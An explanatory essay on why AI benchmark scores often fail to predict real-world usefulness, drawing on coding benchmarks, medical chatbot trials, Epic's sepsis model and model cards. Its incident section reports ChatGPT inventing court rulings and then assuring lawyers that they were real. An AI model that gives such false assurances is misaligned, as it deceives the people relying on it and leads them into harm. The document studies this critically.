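Developers can also improve a benchmark score by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. The model may then be better at programming in general, or only at that benchmark. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues tested seven public models that other groups had fine-tuned on SWE-bench-style work.

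The researchers chose a setting that should have favoured these models. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used version of the benchmark. They made three new kinds of task from Django's code: writing a missing function from its description, finishing a half-written function, and repairing a broken one. They also used LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems.

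Fine-tuning had raised the seven models' SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points. On the other four tests, the fine-tuned models did worse than the originals in 18 of 28 comparisons and better in 10. SWE-agent-LM-32B is a fairly typical case:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.0% | 40.2% |
| Writing a Django function | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Finishing a Django function | 60.2% | 55.2% |
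| Repairing a Django function | 47.4% | 40.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.2% | 25.2% |

Most of the smaller changes could be noise, since each model answered each question once, but the large gain on SWE-bench clearly did not carry over. Shibaev and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned two models themselves on each Django task in turn. All six resulting models improved by 5 to 23 points on the task they were trained on, but scores fell in 13 of 18 comparisons on other tests.

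Nearly half of the newly failed answers on the Django tasks had a format or layout fault, often because the models wrapped their code in the format they had learned for working as agents. The rest contained programming mistakes. In a follow-up, the researchers let models write the missing Django functions as agents, in up to ten steps. SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 40% and its original version only 9%. Here the benefit of training carried over to a new task because the way of working was the same. But both versions solved far more, around 65%, when they wrote the function without agent software. During fine-tuning, the model seems to have learned mostly how to use the agent software.

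Results for large commercial models were more consistent. On all three Django tasks, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the smaller Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet on two of the tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on two. Comparisons between companies were less stable. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were within two points of each other at writing and finishing functions, but GPT-5 repaired 80% of the broken ones and Gemini 3 Pro repaired 61%. This evidence is limited because the models date from 2025 and the researchers ran them mainly to check that the tasks were solvable.

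In *RealSWE*, the best model stayed the best and the two weakest stayed at the bottom. A large difference between two general models on one coding benchmark will probably show up on another. A difference of two or three points may well not, and if a developer has trained a model specifically to score well on one benchmark, separate evidence is needed for other tasks.

### The same puzzles in seven languages

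Comparing languages is harder than comparing coding requests, because a translated question may be easier or harder than the original. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using puzzles that depend very little on wording. In one, the model must rank players from a list of match results. In another, it must follow a sequence of keys from room to room and say where it ends up. Codes such as A1234 replace people's names, native speakers checked the few sentence patterns, and the formatting instructions stay in English.

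The researchers tested four models on five kinds of puzzle in English, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Tamil and Telugu. They could make each puzzle as hard as they liked by adding players, rooms or steps. They used 20 levels of difficulty, with 50 puzzles per level in each language, for about 140,000 prompts in all.

In every language, the models solved almost all of the easiest puzzles and failed on the hardest. At intermediate difficulty, accuracy often fell sooner in other languages than in English. Jain and colleagues report the gap at the difficulty level where it is widest. For Gemini 3 Flash on the puzzle with rooms and keys, accuracy was 53 points lower in Hindi than in English and 28 points lower in Chinese. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on a puzzle about a merchant's transactions, it was 61 points lower in Arabic. The average gap over all levels would be much smaller.

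A developer who tests only easy questions could therefore correctly conclude that a model is as good in Hindi as in English on those questions, but the conclusion might not hold for longer problems of the same kind. A description of what an evaluation covered should include difficulty, along with language and subject. For the Lisbon clinic in the first section, equal scores on short questions in English and Portuguese would not show how well the chatbot handles several pages of medical history.

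The effect of language varied by model and puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash had no significant gap in any language on one of the five puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had none on another. Gemma 4, which Google designed for many languages, had the smallest gaps on average. GLM-5.1, from a Chinese developer, was up to 25 points better in Chinese than in English at finding the shortest path through a network of friends.

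The cause of the gaps remains unclear. When the researchers translated some of the puzzles back into English, the models did about as well as on the original English versions, so translation errors probably don't explain the gaps. The amount of reasoning before answering didn't clearly explain them either. Equal performance on these puzzles would show little about more delicate uses of language, such as reassuring a worried patient, because the researchers deliberately removed almost all such language from the puzzles.

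### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues that compared models' results on medical licensing exams with their diagnoses for cases from real hospital records. Performance was up to 15% lower on the hospital cases. Unlike an exam question, which contains everything needed to answer it, a hospital case requires a doctor to find out what is wrong bit by bit. The models are now more than two years old, so the size of the drop is mainly of historical interest. The study also used only patients' records, so it didn't test what happens when patients use the models themselves.

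Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant received up to two short medical stories from a set of ten. The stories described symptoms that might occur at home, such as a persistent headache, along with the patient's habits and medical history, some of it irrelevant. Participants had to choose what to do on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

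Three doctors had revised the stories until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. A participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from this list.

The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots. One had GPT-4o, another had Llama 3, and the third had Command R+, which can search the internet. The fourth group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers. The data come from August to October 2024, so the models were old by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

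First, the researchers gave the full stories directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

The comparison group shows whether the chatbots helped. The drop from 95% can't show this, because a chatbot could lose half its accuracy in real use and still be far better than a search engine. In this trial, people with a chatbot did about as well as people without one at choosing a course of action, but worse at identifying conditions. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the comparison group. If a third of chatbot users named one, that ratio would mean about 47% of the comparison group did.

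The conversations show where information was lost. For each model, the table gives how often the model named a relevant condition when it had the full scenario, how often it mentioned one while talking to a participant, and how many relevant conditions the participants then listed.

| Group | Model alone | Model in conversation | Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
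| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| No assigned chatbot | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Participants often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

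Participants often didn't use even good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users listed the fewest. The differences between the three models are small, but they give little sign that users were better informed when their model mentioned relevant conditions more often.

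The researchers also checked whether tests without users would have predicted these problems. They picked 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and compared each model's score with its users' results. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, a common way to test chatbots without paying to recruit people. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results in identifying conditions were unrelated to those of real people. One possible reason is that simulated patients take advice that humans ignore, since 60.7% is not far below the share of real conversations in which the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition.

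The participants in this trial were not ill, and a person in real pain might describe the symptoms better or worse than someone reading about them. The stories covered common conditions. Participants were paid £2.25 each and may not have tried hard, but low effort would affect all four groups, so it cannot easily explain why the chatbot users did worse than the others. The scoring rule may account for some of the fall from 95%, because an answer that lists more conditions is more likely to be right, and participants listed only 1.3 on average.

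No repeat of the trial with newer models seems to have been published, so it remains unclear whether they would do better with the public. One newer study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but it didn't involve any users. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three models made some major safety errors, particularly in urgent cases. The study limits its findings to the prompts, settings, interfaces and period it tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they don't know whether the models' users would benefit.

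### How much of the gap a benchmark could show

Raman and colleagues used data from this trial to split the fall from 95% to 34% into steps. Each step drops one assumption built into the original test of the models:

- Doctors wrote the descriptions. With patients' own wording in a single message, accuracy falls from 95% to 83%, a loss of 12 points.
- The model gets everything in one message. With a conversation of several messages, accuracy falls from 83% to 64%, a loss of 19 points.
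- The model's answer is final. When people decide for themselves, accuracy falls from 64% to 34%, a loss of 30 points.

In symbols, the evaluation–deployment gap is the sum of the contributions Γ of the separate assumptions:

performance in use − performance in the test = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ = −12 − 19 − 30 = −61 points

The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, but the total does not. Suppose the researchers had introduced the conversation first and kept the doctors' wording. A doctor's description already contains all the important symptoms, so spreading it over several messages might reduce performance less. The second row of the table uses an invented figure of 85% for this case.

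| Order | Loss from patients' wording | Loss from conversation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording first (measured) | 95 − 83 = 12 | 83 − 64 = 19 | 31 |
| Conversation first (invented) | 85 − 64 = 21 | 95 − 85 = 10 | 31 |

Whether the conversation or the wording looks like the bigger problem depends on the order in which the two changes are made, because the effect of a vague first message varies with the rest of the conversation. Raman and colleagues therefore treat the numbers as a rough guide to what to test first. An assumption that accounts for a large loss in several different orders is probably important.

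They call the first two assumptions *task assumptions*. A researcher can test these by comparing benchmark conversations with real ones, and can then improve the benchmark, for example by including messages that patients wrote. The third is an *outcome assumption*. It concerns what people do after reading the reply, which no set of questions and model answers can show, however realistic the questions are. Researchers have to watch people make decisions to measure the last 30 points. If people nearly always followed a chatbot's advice, testing the advice alone would be enough.

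The even split into 31 and 30 points is uncertain, partly because it depends on putting people's decisions last. Participants might have followed clear advice based on a doctor's complete description more readily than advice from a muddled conversation, in which case their decisions would account for less of the gap. The 64% figure is also a little lower than any of the three that Bean and colleagues report for relevant conditions mentioned in conversation, which average about 69%. With 69%, the task assumptions would account for 26 points and people's decisions for 35.

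Either way, the human part is large in this trial. Raman and colleagues analysed only one study and warn that the numbers may not apply elsewhere. They acknowledge that some assumptions concern both the task and the outcome, and propose that benchmark designers state such assumptions in a standard form.

### Health workers and doctors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports an earlier trial in which, as in the trial with the public, a model did well alone but did not clearly help its users, even though they were doctors. Among the 50 doctors, those who could use the model scored 76% on diagnostic cases, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. The difference could easily be chance, though the trial was too small to rule out a benefit of up to 8 points. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

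These were written cases. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used real patients instead, with doctors on site and laboratory tests to check the results. The trial took place in two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers with about three years of training treated the patients (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, a presentation of the project). The researchers did not adapt the language model to the clinics, partly because many places that might want such help have no records to adapt it with.

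For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, received comments from the model and could then revise the plan. The researchers could therefore compare the plan before and after the comments. A doctor at the clinic also examined the patient independently, and laboratory tests showed who had malaria, anaemia or a urinary tract infection.

Abaluck and colleagues report that health workers were very satisfied with the model's advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic doctors who later read a sample of the notes, without knowing which plans the model had helped with, preferred the assisted ones. But the doctors who had seen the patients found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for anaemia and urinary infections that did. They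 did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

The academic reviewers saw only the notes, which a language model is very good at making look complete, while the on-site doctors could also look at the patient. Raman and colleagues count this as another outcome assumption, namely that a plan experts like on paper is also better for the patient. If the researchers had stopped at the reviewers' ratings, which are much easier to collect, they would have reported a clear benefit.

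The results come from two clinics and one use of the model, commenting on plans that a health worker had already written, so they do not show that such advice is useless everywhere. A different model, or one that asked questions before the health worker wrote the plan, might do better.

### The scope of a trial

Trials with real users come closer to deployment than benchmarks do, but each trial also has a limited scope. In an invented example, two schools test the same AI tutor, each with a randomly chosen comparison group. At the first school, teachers lead a daily session with the tutor, and pupils' mathematics scores rise. At the second, pupils can choose to use the tutor at home, but few do, and scores stay the same.

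Both results can be correct, but their average would not describe either school. The second trial is good evidence of what happens when pupils like these are offered the tutor, but much weaker evidence of what happens when they use it regularly.

If the schools also differ in the age of their pupils or in the test they use, nobody can tell from these trials alone whether the teachers caused the difference in results. To find out, researchers would have to give the tutor to comparable classes and add teacher-led sessions in only some of them.

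*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to state the scope of each trial. It also describes problems that trials of medicines rarely face. A company may update its model partway through a trial, so the result reflects more than one version. People in the comparison group may also use a chatbot without telling anyone. A trial of an AI tutor would then partly compare chatbot users with each other, and it could miss a real benefit of the tutor.

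## Deployed systems used beyond what was tested

Most AI products go into use without a randomised trial. Evidence about them comes mainly from records kept for other reasons, such as hospital charts, complaints and court papers. These records can show how often a system was wrong, but usually not whether its users would have done better without it, because they lack a comparison group like the one in Bean and colleagues' trial.

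### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

The clearest measured case is a sepsis model that predates language models in hospitals. Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs stop working properly, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released a statistical model that uses data from a patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital sets the score at which staff get an alert. Epic developed the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported its accuracy at three sites. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it.

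Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

In 2021 a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, where it had an AUROC of 0.63. The table shows the results at an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. Some cells were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

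| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| All stays | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709 ÷ 2,552), and only 12% of its alerts were correct (843 ÷ 6,971). Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Singh explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Singh did not think that Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic's figure was evidence of how well the model detects sepsis that clinicians recognise,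 at the time they recognise it. It was much weaker evidence of how well the model finds patients whom staff might otherwise miss, which Epic itself described as the model's purpose.

The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which made the problem worse. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order can look accurate without giving the doctor new information. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did little better than chance when it used only data from before treatment or tests.

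Accuracy also varied between sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for nine hospitals in one study. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Conditions can also change within one hospital. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many.

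### Epic's reply and the new version

Epic disputed the 2021 study. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company's argument that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. This is a fair point about the number of false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed in the study. The AUROC would stay the same because it does not depend on the threshold.

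Epic also told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers had skipped the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before deploying the model. This objection is stronger, but if it is right, the need for tuning was an important limit on the model's scope. Epic says its customers have complete transparency into the model. Outside researchers and patients have less, because Epic keeps its model descriptions on a website that requires institutional access.

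Finally, Epic pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The Michigan team used the same number as a criticism, since 183 is only 7% of the sepsis cases. That is one such patient for every 38 alerts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long staff take to check an alert and how much sooner those patients would get treatment, which old records can't show.

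Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that work began in February 2021, a few months before the study came out, so the study's criticism cannot have been the original reason for the update. Epic replaced its definition of sepsis with an international consensus definition and let hospitals tune the model on their own patients. It recommends at least 35,000 patient encounters for tuning, which a small hospital may take a long time to collect.

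The new version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version. This time the results supported the developer's figures, at least for hospitals that tune the model first, as all four health systems had done.

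One hospital couldn't copy another's alert threshold for the sepsis model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the test.

Measured performance also depends on how predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the new version when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when every prediction counts. A nurse who sees a single score is closer to the second situation. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one.

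### Whether patients were better off

These accuracy figures don't show whether the alerts helped patients, and Wong and colleagues say their study wasn't designed to measure effects on deaths.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarises one hospital's randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For 285 of them, staff saw a sepsis warning and a pharmacist received an automatic notice. The other 313 got standard care. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the warning group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those who got standard care.

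Siwicki explains in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the warning system was Epic's. The Cleveland study appeared in 2021, before the new version existed, so the model that did so poorly in Michigan was part of an intervention that seems to have helped patients in Cleveland. Hospital deaths and length of stay did not differ significantly between the groups, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe. The study tested the warning and the pharmacist together, and much of the benefit might come from having a pharmacist who gets a notice and starts preparing antibiotics. The study is good evidence for that combination in that emergency department, and weaker evidence for a hospital that just switches on the alerts.

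### A review of 28 cases

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) covers a much wider range of systems. It lists 28 cases in which a system did well on some measure but, the paper argues, fell short in practice, and describes three recurring failures. Nine of the cases come from education, nine from health care, six from software, and four from law and civil rights.

*Proxy displacement* means treating a proxy as if it were the thing that matters, such as assuming that code is secure because it runs correctly. In one study, about 40% of the programs that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot completed contained a known type of security weakness, which functional tests don't detect.

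*Temporal collapse* means mistaking a short-term result for a lasting one. Woebot, a mental health chatbot, reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but systematic reviews of such chatbots found only weak and mixed evidence of benefit at longer follow-up. Likewise, a student who finishes more assignments with an AI system may do no better in an exam taken without it. A scope statement should therefore specify how long after use the evaluators measured the result, and whether people still had the system then.

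*Distributional concealment* occurs when a good average hides bad results for some groups or places. For example, several models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays learned to recognise the hospital or the scanner instead of the disease, so they failed on images from elsewhere.

The categories are useful, but Mondal and Bhardwaj don't explain how they chose the cases, and the paper gives the number of cases as 28, then 25, then 24. Several cases are not AI deployments. One is an inference from research on memory that AI summaries plausibly weaken learning, and another concerns false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care. The entry for Epic's sepsis model describes its accuracy in the outside test as high or reasonable, although the cited study found an AUC of 0.63.

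A bigger problem is that every case on the list is a failure. Failures lead to lawsuits, news stories and journal articles, while a system that works as intended rarely does. The list shows that these failures happen in several fields, but not how common they are. For example, 28 failures would be a rate of 70% among 40 deployments, but 0.7% among 4,000. The list is therefore not enough to support Mondal and Bhardwaj's conclusion that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic.

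Patel and colleagues avoided part of this problem by searching three databases for every published outside test of Epic's models and keeping all 22 studies that met their criteria, whatever the result. The table compares AUROCs.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (old version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
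| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |

Two of the six models scored almost the same in outside tests and one scored slightly lower, so the sepsis model was not typical. But the averages hide large differences. The readmission model reached 0.76 at one hospital but only 0.51 among 467 patients receiving antibiotics by infusion or injection outside hospital. Patel and colleagues also warn that researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, which would make the outside figures too high.

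Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure *utility*, the change in what a person can do:

U = C(after) − C(before)

where C stands for a set of measures such as the quality of decisions or how much someone remembers. They allow "before" to mean either the person's ability before using the system or their ability without it at the same later date. These can give very different answers. Suppose a pupil scores 50 in September and 70 in December after using an AI tutor. The gain is 20 points, but if similar pupils without the tutor also rose from 50 to 68, the tutor probably added only about 2. Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend comparing people alone, the AI alone and both together.

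### What people ask for and what benchmarks contain

Very few uses of a language model get the scrutiny that the sepsis model did. A buyer mostly has benchmark scores, so it matters whether the benchmarks contain anything like the intended use. Diddee and colleagues, whose search tool was described earlier, took some of their use cases from Clio, Anthropic's collection of real-world uses of AI, including everyday requests such as tips for winter gardening.

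The tool, BenchBrowser, first uses a language model to turn the use case into three invented test questions in different formats, because a plain description such as "understanding geopolitical tensions in Southeast Asia" doesn't look much like a benchmark question. It then searches about 70,000 real benchmark items for those closest in meaning to the invented questions. Finally, another language model removes items that are obviously off topic. A search takes about five seconds.

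To look for gaps, Diddee and colleagues took 20 broad abilities and varied one detail of each in six ways. For writing a function in a given programming language, these are the shares of retrieved items that a language model judged fully relevant:

| Language | Relevant items |
|---|---|
| Python | 86.7% |
| C++ | 74.1% |
| Rust | 47.8% |
| JavaScript | 34.6% |
| Java | 28.6% |
| Go | 10.0% |

JavaScript and Java are among the most widely used programming languages, yet both rank below Rust, which far fewer people use. Benchmark designers have evidently not chosen languages by how many programmers use them. The spread was smaller for stories, from 75.9% for fantasy to 51.7% for historical fiction.

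These percentages depend on the language model's judgement, so the researchers asked ten specialists to check it. Three specialists rated each item, giving 4,260 ratings across 71 use cases. For concrete applications, the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 were nearly the same, at 0.74 from the specialists and 0.75 from the model. For use cases that already had a dedicated benchmark, the averages were 0.58 from the specialists and 0.88 from the model. The specialists also often disagreed with each other, mostly about whether an item was fully or only partly relevant. The large gap between Python and Go is therefore more trustworthy than the small one between JavaScript and Java.

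Finding relevant items does not guarantee a useful score. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on a dedicated benchmark and again on the items that the tool had found for the same use case. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and calculated

Δ = τ(dedicated benchmark) − τ(retrieved items)

The first term is the agreement between the full benchmark and a random sample the same size as the retrieved set. Subtracting from it accounts for the less reliable ranking that any small test gives. Δ was close to zero for some use cases, but for others the ranking of models partly reversed. On questions about Hinduism, the best models on a multiple-choice test fell nearly to the bottom on items from HellaSwag, where a model has to continue a text. One of those items was about how to learn about ancient Hinduism, so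 it matched the subject but required hardly any knowledge of the religion. A buyer who finds plenty of test items on a subject still has to read some of them to see what they test.

The researchers had a language model write use-case descriptions based on Clio, and gave each description equal weight. The comparison therefore shows which uses have few matching tests, but not what share of people's actual requests goes untested. Measuring that share would require combining the coverage figures with counts of how often people make each kind of request.

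### Three incidents

Three of the cases that Mondal and Bhardwaj list ended in public disputes or damaging disclosures. Each involved a use for which the available evidence was limited or irrelevant.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, lawyers relied on six court rulings that ChatGPT had invented. The citations looked right, and when the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases existed, it answered that they did. The judge sanctioned the lawyers and ordered them to notify the judges whose names appeared on the false opinions. The lawyers had not relied on any test of whether ChatGPT's citations were real. Researchers later tested specialised legal products and found that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research gave false or unsupported answers to 33% of queries.

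A scope statement might have helped, but only if the lawyers had read it. When they thought to check, they asked the same system that had made the mistake. A general warning that ChatGPT can be wrong would probably have helped them less than a sentence saying that nobody had tested it for finding case law and that every citation needs to be looked up in a legal database.

Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, is a stronger case for disclosure. Internal IBM documents showed that its developers had used a small number of invented patient cases and the treatment preferences of a single institution. The evaluation measured how well the system agreed with doctors there. Clinicians reportedly called some of its recommendations "unsafe and incorrect". This hurt the hospitals that had paid for the system and would have done far more harm to any patient whose doctor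 followed bad advice, though the review records no such injury. IBM knew about the single institution and could have disclosed it in one line, so that hospitals with different patients or drugs would have known to run their own tests first.

SafeRent sells landlords a score for prospective tenants. Applicants with housing vouchers alleged that the score ignored the vouchers, which cover about 73% of the rent on average, and was disproportionately low for Black and Hispanic applicants. If they were right, the system harmed renters who had not chosen it and had no reason to see its documentation. A warning that SafeRent had not validated the score for voucher holders could have helped them only if landlords had acted on it. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop issuing automatic "approve" or "decline" recommendations for voucher applicants in certain circumstances for five years. In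 those circumstances, landlords have to make the decision themselves, even if they have read nothing about the score's limits.

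## How model cards and evaluation reports record scope

Researchers and companies have proposed many standard documents with a place for the kind of one-line disclosure IBM could have made about Watson for Oncology. Some describe a model, others a dataset, a finished product or a test, and a buyer often needs more than one.

### The model card

Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to be one or two pages long, with nine sections. The table shows how each section helps document a model's scope, with entries from their sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

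| Section | What it contributes | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date and version | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Uses, users and exclusions | Adding cartoon smiles, describing photographs to blind people, finding smiling photographs; not detecting emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect results | Eight potential factors, two of them evaluated |
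| Metrics | Measures of performance and decision thresholds | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | What the test contained and why | Part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | What the model learned from | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both |
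| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and harms | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | No results by race or skin type |

The section on intended use has three fields. *Primary intended uses* can be as broad as "labelling images" or as narrow as recognising plants in the Pacific Northwest. Naming the *primary intended users*, such as hobbyists or businesses, gives readers some idea of the range of inputs the model can handle. The *out-of-scope uses* field lists products that people might confuse with the model and settings where they might be tempted to try it.

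Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of out-of-scope notes from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples restricts a classifier to black-and-white images, with a referral to another classifier from the same group for colour photographs. This is more helpful than a bare prohibition because the reader also learns what to use instead.

A good entry also gives a reason. The smile detector is unsuitable for detecting emotions because the people who labelled the photographs judged how a face looked, not what the person felt. The card doesn't mention shops, but a shop that wants to measure customer satisfaction with a camera can work out from this reason that the detector is unsuitable.

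In *What You Prompt Is What You Get*, Caut, Zenebe and colleagues (2026) describe a program that uses a language model to turn statistics on Premier League footballers from the 2017–18 season into short descriptions. They rule out using it for professional scouting, partly because the data are old but mainly because the program can do too little. Loading this season's statistics would therefore not make it suitable for a club.

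### Factors that matter and factors that someone tested

A reader can compare the two lists in the factors section, relevant factors and evaluated factors, to find what nobody tested. For the smile detector, the relevant factors are gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. CelebA has labels only for gender and age, so the gap is easy to work out:

8 relevant factors − 2 evaluated factors = 6 untested factors

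A phone maker can see at once that nobody measured how the detector performs in dim light. The developer did not have to run extra tests to disclose this.

Subtracting the evaluated factors from the relevant ones reveals only the gaps that the developer thought of. Glasses and face masks are not on the list of relevant factors, so the subtraction does not show that the test left them out. A factor can also count as evaluated when the test covered it only crudely. CelebA's labels divide people into young and old by appearance. The card recommends the detector particularly for younger audiences, but a result for young-looking celebrities is weak evidence about children.

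Results for separate groups can also change the recommended use. When the smile detector classified an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed smiles more often among men as a whole than among women. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the detector may not suit a diverse audience and is probably most useful where detecting smiles matters more than detecting their absence, such as in an app that collects fun moments.

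"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends testing on more than the expected users. For a model meant for a workplace where most people are alike, it suggests one test set that matches the staff and another with people who may be harder for the model, such as children and the elderly. The second set shows how the model performs when people use it slightly outside its intended purpose, as often happens.

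A model card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that standardisation can prevent misleading cards any time soon, so they also want outside audits. Dhar and colleagues add that, for general-purpose models, the template does not require developers to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a scoring rule. It also has no dedicated place for safety tests. These omissions matter more for a language model with dozens of scores than for a smile detector with one task.

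### Documents on data, services and prompts

Some limits come from the data. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed *data statements* for text collections, with an emphasis on which groups of people the text represents. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets*, which cover a dataset's origin, contents and uses. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) describes both as forerunners of its format. A data statement might show the Lisbon clinic that most of the Portuguese training text came from Brazil, which would tell the clinic what to test but not how well the model would do.

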